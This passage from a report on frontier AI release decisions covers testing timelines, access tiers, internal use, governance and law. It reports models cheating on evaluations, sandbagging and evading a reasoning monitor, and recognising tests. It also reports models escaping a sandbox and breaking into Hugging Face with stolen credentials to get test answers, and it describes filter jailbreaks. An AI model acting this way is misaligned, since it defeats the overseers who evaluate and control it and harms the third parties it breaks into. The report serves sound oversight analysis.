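But delay can harm other people too. At the time of Kalra and Paddock's report, about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and human error caused more than 90% of crashes. If driverless cars are even somewhat safer than human drivers, more people could die while we wait for proof, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues in its title. Delaying an AI model that helps defenders find security flaws before criminals do could also harm people. A government that used the formula would have to raise both the cost of faults and the cost of delay, and for some products it might want an earlier release than the company does.

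### How long outside testers get

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model and spot checks to collect published testing times for models up to GPT-5.5. The table lists some of these times and the documents miclchen quotes, along with OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Testing time | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
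| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |
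| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI's system card |

The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days of testing for most methods and serious risks. None of the testing times in the table is that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before release.

Companies often don't publish these times, so the ones in the table may not be typical. The table also covers only outside testers, and developers spend longer on their own tests. OpenAI already had results that worried it on August 7, 2026, nearly four weeks before it released Astra.

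Whether a few days are enough depends on the kind of test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, can test a new model on its existing questions fairly quickly. But such automated tests often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tests that involve people take longer and provide stronger evidence. In one kind, novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. Three days is probably too short to recruit the novices, run the simulation and analyse the results.

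Outside testers are not guaranteed access to a model. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 but got no access to its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Another outside partner did test Mythos 5.1 and saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

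### What the testers could not check

METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks, one of the longest outside tests on record. It concentrated on whether the model could cause a catastrophic loss of control, and did not assess the model's alignment or the danger of people misusing it. It also had an AI system review the model's reasoning to check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. METR's confidence in the results depended partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

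Evaluators sometimes have too little time to complete an assessment. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release and decided not to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer to develop. AISI was unable to finish testing how well monitoring works when GPT-6 Astra acts as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI released the model to the public even though agents were one of its main uses.

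METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was cheating, which more testing time would not have fixed. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

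The result depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks would narrow the statistical range, but it wouldn't settle how to count the cheating.

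METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for speeding up AI research. It relied on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR (2025) had reasoned similarly about GPT-4.5, judging large risks unlikely mainly because of what it knew about frontier models in general. This approach is sensible when a model is slightly better than the last one, but it would be much less reliable after a sudden leap in capabilities, when people most need the tests to work.

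METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It worried more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra raises that concern because it misbehaved far less than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests and was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Astra may be better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but METR had warned that ordinary tests before release could not show whether a model was better aligned or just better at avoiding detection. To find out, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which is part of the case for having assessors work inside the company.

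### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, testers checked whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would go along with a user's political opinions. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), the model replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked them to be honest about what they were doing. The testers called the test "somewhat clumsy".

The problem has grown since then. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra that September, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% when Astra reasoned for as long as it could.

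This undermines the 3/n rule. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, testers learn little from a clean result about what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. Suppose testers see no failures in 20,000 runs, but the model suspects a test in half of them. If they count only the other 10,000, the highest plausible failure rate doubles, from 1.5 to 3 in 10,000. If the model suspected a test every time without mentioning it, testers would learn nothing from even a million clean runs about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Apollo therefore warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned, or that it wasn't.

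Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work was fairly convincing. Another model, shown a real record and one of Astra's simulated records, mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Astra still voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, while models doing the original work had done so in 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the better evidence that Astra's improvement is real.

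But OpenAI could remove only the suspicions that the models wrote down. In a separate experiment, it told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it tends to do this unprompted. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is now weaker evidence that a model lacks them, and OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably.

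Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened with Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations. Those results also depended on how the task was worded. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A company with a 1% limit on such attacks would have failed the model under the first wording and passed it under the second.

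The gap between settings is even wider for Mythos 5.1. In one simulation, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of the model's runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. The system card that covers Mythos 5.1 also describes incidents that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The two figures cover different kinds of behaviour, so the comparison is rough. Still, the simulation was useful for finding possible failures but would be a poor basis for estimating how often they will occur.

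### The version that ships

Testers often examine a model while the developer is still working on it. METR had an earlier version of GPT-4.5, AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release, and Apollo tested a "near-final" version of GPT-6 Astra. Early access gives the developer time to act on what testers find, but further training may then change the behaviour they measured. Developers sometimes avoid this problem by giving testers the final version, as OpenAI did when it gave METR GPT-5.6 Sol.

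Even when testers get the final model, it can differ from the product the public uses. Developers often give testers a version without the usual refusals and filters, because these would hide how much the model can do. This is the right way to look for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't show how well the filters work. Testing only the public product can hide the model's abilities. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent organisations had this problem when they tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model refused some questions and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the organisations couldn't always tell which model they were measuring. Some also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

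The product can also change after release. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has more opportunities to go wrong than a model that only answers questions. OpenAI says that longer runs, new tools or different instructions could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

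A developer could partly address this by repeating its automated tests on the exact version it plans to ship, and again whenever it gives the model new tools. Those tests are quick and fairly cheap. Expert testing is much harder to repeat, because three weeks of it on the final version would mean holding back a finished model for three weeks.

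## Choosing between public release, limited access, internal use and cancellation

Once testing ends, the developer has to decide who can use the model and on what terms. It can publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and can give access to the public, approved users, or only their own staff. They can also shut a model down. The options differ most in how far the company can reverse its choice later.

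| Option | What the developer can undo | Who gains most | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing, once people have copies | Anyone with enough computing power, including rivals | The public, because users can remove the safeguards |
| General access | Future use, but not what users have already done | Customers, and the company through sales | The public, if users get past the safeguards |
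| Vetted users only | Future use, one account at a time | The chosen organisations and the people they protect | Outsiders, if a vetted user abuses the model or loses an account to a thief |
| Internal use | Future use, if the model stays contained and nobody steals it | The company and its research | Outsiders, if the model escapes or a thief copies it |
| No use | The decision itself, if the company keeps the weights | People whom the model might have harmed | People whom it might have helped |

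### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others online. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers from Brown University had already trained and published their own copy.

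The nine months gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. But OpenAI had set no measurable test for moving from one size to the next. It also couldn't reverse any step, since each one put another set of weights on the internet.

Some people saw the delay as a publicity stunt, and the suspicion returned in 2026. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, likens Anthropic's handling of its new model to OpenAI's early practice of advertising a model's danger while keeping it from nearly everyone. The comparison describes the method fairly, but Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019.

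### Claude Mythos Preview and the condition for wider access

Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software by the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026. An attacker could have used the same ability to break into that software. Anthropic therefore limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and later extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

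Anthropic hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On June 9 it announced that the safeguards were ready and released Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic had some solid evidence for this. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to do a wide range of forbidden things, and they had found none in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic had also set the filters to block far more than they needed to, although fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them.

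But Anthropic put no number on "reliably" and was judging its own work. The US government disagreed with its judgment and, three days after the release, issued an order that took the model offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the filters and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, including one that another company was already selling. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of ordinary programming requests.

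The condition was probably met in substance, because the evidence Anthropic published indicates that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a failure. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A company could use such a scale to set a release condition that outsiders could test.

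Being able to recall a hosted model is useful in an emergency, but a recall leaves customers who have built their work around the model without it, with no warning. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can currently apply for access to the model without filters, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards. Anthropic has never released the unfiltered version to the public. Approved users pay about a third of the Mythos Preview price per token.

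Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 61.7% on one cybersecurity test, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 is sold as an ordinary product with those safeguards on, so much now depends on them. A vetted Mythos customer is mainly buying fewer refusals, and a criminal who found a universal jailbreak for Opus 5.5 could get similar abilities without any vetting.

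### OpenAI's graded access

OpenAI had been moving towards a similar system since February 2026, when it began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the danger depends on who uses a model as well as what it can do. OpenAI didn't think it should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to rely on identity checks and clear criteria instead. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

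The May version had three levels. Suppose a security engineer wants to check whether a fix for a known flaw works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would refuse to write a working attack on the flaw. GPT-5.5 with trusted access would write one for use on a test system, but would refuse to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would also try it on a live website. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much better at hacking.

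In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying users, limiting what they could do and detecting misuse. In August it offered vetted defenders a less restricted form of GPT-5.6 Sol, at a time when many of them were complaining about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI had not said how much improvement would be enough, so nobody can say whether it had met its own condition for broadening access.

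OpenAI first released the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on June 26 because the US government had asked it to, and it told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process routine, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI released the model to the public thirteen days later, after the Trump administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026).

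GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern in September. OpenAI gave it to selected organisations first and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting the model's hacking abilities would stop some businesses and public agencies from using it to fix their own systems, and that its monitors might interrupt work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

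### Open weights and the length of a head start

A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, even if it later discovers that the model is dangerous. It can take down its own copy, but other people will still have theirs. They can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it where no company monitors what they ask.

Many people want open models because of this same independence. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to anyone, researchers can examine its inner workings, and no government can switch it off from abroad as Washington did with Fable 5.

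Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months on its index of overall capability. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures could understate the lag if developers of open models train towards well-known benchmarks.

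If the cybersecurity figure held for Mythos Preview, then by October or November 2026 anyone could have downloaded a model about as good at hacking and removed its safeguards. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Building an attack from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows an attacker where to look. Defenders who use a head start to find and repair flaws therefore also have to get the repairs onto people's computers quickly.

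So limited access seems to gain about half a year. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but too short to rely on if a power station's operators update its computers once a year. No single company can extend this period much, because its length depends on what the developers of open models do next.

### How an internal model broke into Hugging Face

Keeping a model inside the company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but doesn't stop the model itself from causing harm. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) says it had never intended to release the prototype.

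The models escaped the environment for OpenAI's hacking test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that connected it to the outside. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems to get them. Along the way, they used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no sign of any aim beyond a better test score.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products, which it had turned off for the test, would have prevented all this. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol was under weaker control inside the company than in public use. That is normal in a test of dangerous abilities, but it means internal use can be the riskier option unless the company adds other protections in place of those it removes. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more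 capable.

The incident also put a defender at a disadvantage. Hugging Face investigated the attack with open models of its own, and OpenAI brought the company into the trusted access programme only afterwards. Writing the day after OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Simon Willison saw this as strong evidence that uneven access to models makes software harder to secure (Willison, 2026). Still, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with the weaker tools, so the incident doesn't show that better access would have changed the outcome.

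Afterwards OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. A company can hardly do more to give up a model without deleting its weights. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it gave up the product but kept the underlying model for later versions.

### Whether the strongest models should stay inside

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates over release at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that by November many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit first.

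OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of its models, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company disputed that there is a debate. The sources are anonymous, though, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or a majority of the research staff.

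The first argument for keeping such models internal is that it limits misuse. Criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't access, and rivals can't copy it by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to copy its public models this way, so withholding the best ones might keep open models further behind and give defenders more time.

The public could still get some of the benefits of an unreleased model. Mills describes a proposal under which companies would keep their models private but offer the models' capabilities through products for business, science and mathematics. This already happens to some extent. An unreleased version of Claude produced the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and mathematicians can use the proof without access to the model. The proposal would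 work less well for defenders, who need to run a model on their own private code.

An internal-only policy would also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes her and adds that this makes the model's weights much more attractive to thieves. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without its filters, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use has to guard it at least as well as one that sells access.

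If companies kept their best models for internal use, outsiders would also know less about them. Ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. Some disclosure rules take effect only when a company releases a model. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's launch partners had access to Mythos Preview weeks before the company published the risk discussion its policy calls for when it publicly deploys a much more capable model. Anthropic could answer that a handful of partners is not the public, and its policy doesn't define what counts as public. But if sharing a model with some of the world's largest software companies isn't public deployment, neither is internal use, so a company that never released its best model might never have to publish the discussion.

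The most serious objection to withholding a model is that the company's models would keep improving. Companies use their internal models to build the next ones, so withholding a model doesn't slow that work. Losing sales might slow it, because frontier training is expensive and investors expect a return. But a company could keep selling older models to pay for research on the unreleased ones, and the gap between the models it has and those outsiders can examine would then grow with each generation.

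Internal use is a reasonable way to gain a few months, provided that the developer monitors the model at least as closely as it would a public one and lets some outsiders test it. It is much harder to defend as a permanent policy. Vetted access carries more risk of misuse, but it lets people who don't work for the developer use the model and report what they find.

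## Who can hold back a release: executives, outside assessors and governments

The developer makes all of these choices unless somebody can overrule it. In November, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required) to hold it back" if they see signs of trouble. In the United States, holding back a model is still mostly voluntary. Nearly everyone who can stop a release beforehand works for the company or sits on its board. Outsiders have recently gained more access to Anthropic and OpenAI, but they aren't known to have the power to block a model. Governments can do more, though most of the new laws only require companies to publish information.

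### Two executives at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough and whether its plans for development and release can go ahead. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. As of December 2, the July version of the policy was the newest that Anthropic (2026) listed.

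The two executives must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Normally neither body has to agree.

The one exception is that both the board and the trust must approve a release if a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that releasing the model would add little to the existing danger. Anthropic might argue this if its next model could help someone build a weapon but a rival's model already offered nearly the same help. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the wider reporting system as a way for Anthropic to signal that the whole industry is running too much risk, even if the company decides to continue.

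The executives need approval when they admit that the danger is high and blame it partly on competitors, but they don't need anyone's approval if they wrongly believe that a model is safe. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people making the decision, also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. These presumably include whether a marginal risk argument has played a "major" role, so the officer may have the first say on whether the board gets a vote.

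The executives' evidence comes from a risk report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft it, other employees look for weaknesses, and the executives receive the draft along with the criticism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a severe hidden flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a flaw exists. How reassuring this is depends on the probabilities those phrases stand for. If they mean a 1% chance of a flaw and a 75% chance of containing it, the chance of an uncontained flaw is 0.25%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%, nine times as high. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of its own safety.

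Anthropic doesn't publish a new risk report for every model, but when it releases one significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

The policy requires Anthropic to arrange an outside review only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. The reviewers get the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive 37 days after the board first sees it. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board considers a report, but doesn't yet require it.

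The trust has gained some influence over this process. Since April it has been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They can publish anything except confidential information, but their conclusions aren't binding.

If the executives broke the policy, employees would have a fair chance of noticing. At least 200 of them see the full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. But the company can change the policy: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by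 the day it takes effect, so it could lawfully drop an inconvenient rule but couldn't do so secretly.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who recommend safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. This is a stronger power than the word "oversight" in OpenAI's framework might suggest. The committee's chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former corporate lawyer.

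OpenAI has since reorganised as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows the restructuring, explains that the nonprofit appoints and removes the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. The corporation is supposed to consider only its mission, not its profits, when it makes decisions about safety.

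The committee seems to have used this power. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had delayed model releases. Not For Private Gain calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. That seems fair, because the testimony would fit a delay of a day as well as one of three months. Still, testimony that the committee has used its power is better evidence than the fact that it has the power.

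The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, so it learns the results from the people it is meant to oversee.

In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether its models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and moved the work to other groups. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, cites a Financial Times report that this was part of a reorganisation before OpenAI sells shares to the public. A separate team with its own leader can more easily bring bad news to the board than staff who answer to the managers of a product. The testing itself may still be just as good. GPT-6 Astra went through extensive tests in August, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

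OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs go further than its published rules for releases, because each senior reviewer can veto a run. This gives a single worried reviewer much more influence than a rule that lets the leadership reject a recommendation. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company could change the rule.

### Google DeepMind's launch reviews

Google DeepMind has a body called the Launch Review forum that approves new models, according to Google (2026). Other reviews cover the products that Google builds with those models. A separate AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. ("AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is about as capable as people at most kinds of work.)

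Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in an April update. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes other changes but calls the new section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. Google has no close equivalent of Anthropic's trust or of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

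Google may need such a body less than its rivals do, because most of its income comes from advertising and it could more easily survive delaying a model. But managers at a rich company can also be under pressure to launch, and outsiders have even less evidence of whether Google's reviewers have ever refused to approve a release.

### Assessors who work inside the company

Outside testers usually get a few days or weeks with a nearly finished model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some testers work inside the companies for longer.

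Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, the non-profit evaluator, would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

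| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None known | None known |

Assessors working inside a company can examine models before it decides what to do with them, including models it never releases. They can also talk to the staff who do the work and compare what the company publishes with what it knows. All of this is nearly impossible in a three-day test, and it makes them better placed to tell whether a model is well behaved or just good at avoiding detection, the problem that worried METR in the summer.

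An assessor whose agreement covers only finished models may have no right to see a worrying training run. Delays also matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks apart, so a report on the first that arrived two months late would come out when customers were about to move to the second.

Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners whom US regulators station at large banks. The two have similar access, but bank examiners belong to agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and fine it if it refuses. METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings, although it can tell the public about them, while bank examiners have to keep most of what they find confidential.

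Publicity can still be effective. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's questions about the methods behind Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators have also told legislators things they could hardly learn from a safety policy. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators including METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or simply instruct the models to behave.

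A published warning could also have legal consequences. If an assessor warned that a model was likely to escape and the company released it anyway, the company would have trouble persuading a court that the damage was unforeseeable. Company lawyers will know this, so they may push for narrower assessments and more redactions.

The assessors' greatest vulnerability is that both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and either could decline to renew them if it disliked a report. The assessors have some protection because ending an arrangement just after a critical report would look terrible, but a law guaranteeing access would protect them more.

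### What the law requires before a release

The European Union, California and New York all have frontier-model laws that require companies to disclose information, but only the EU has given a regulator a clear power to take a dangerous model off the market.

| Law | What a developer owes by the time of release | Can officials forbid the model? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission, testing, and measures to reduce serious risks | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
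| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on the model | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A developer has to tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model qualifies. It must also test the model, protect it against theft, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU doesn't license these models, so a company can release one without waiting for permission.

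If the Commission has serious concerns, it can ask the company under Article 93 to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it can also fine a company that doesn't comply. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to continue with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on it by the time they release it. Officials can then compare what the company promised with what it did. But each company sets its own standard for "acceptable", and if the report arrives on the day of release, officials have no time to object beforehand.

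California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. By the time it releases a model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. This is one of the few legal duties that cover models a company never releases.

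The state can't refuse a release under SB 53, but a large developer has to follow the safety framework it publishes. The promises in that framework may be narrower than people expect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company covers legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", and has a separate document for California and the EU. A company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary policy could argue that it hadn't violated SB 53. The state might answer that the company had misled the public, since the law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

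New York came closer to a ban in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

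The ban would have set a legal minimum that a company couldn't lower by rewriting its own policy. "Unreasonable" would have been hard to define, but courts routinely decide what is reasonable.

### Why the laws count arithmetic

All three laws define frontier models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the EU Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion) is presumed to have systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

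By the earlier estimate, training a model with 560 billion parameters on 11.2 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. Doubling the parameters and the text would raise the total to 1.5 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds.

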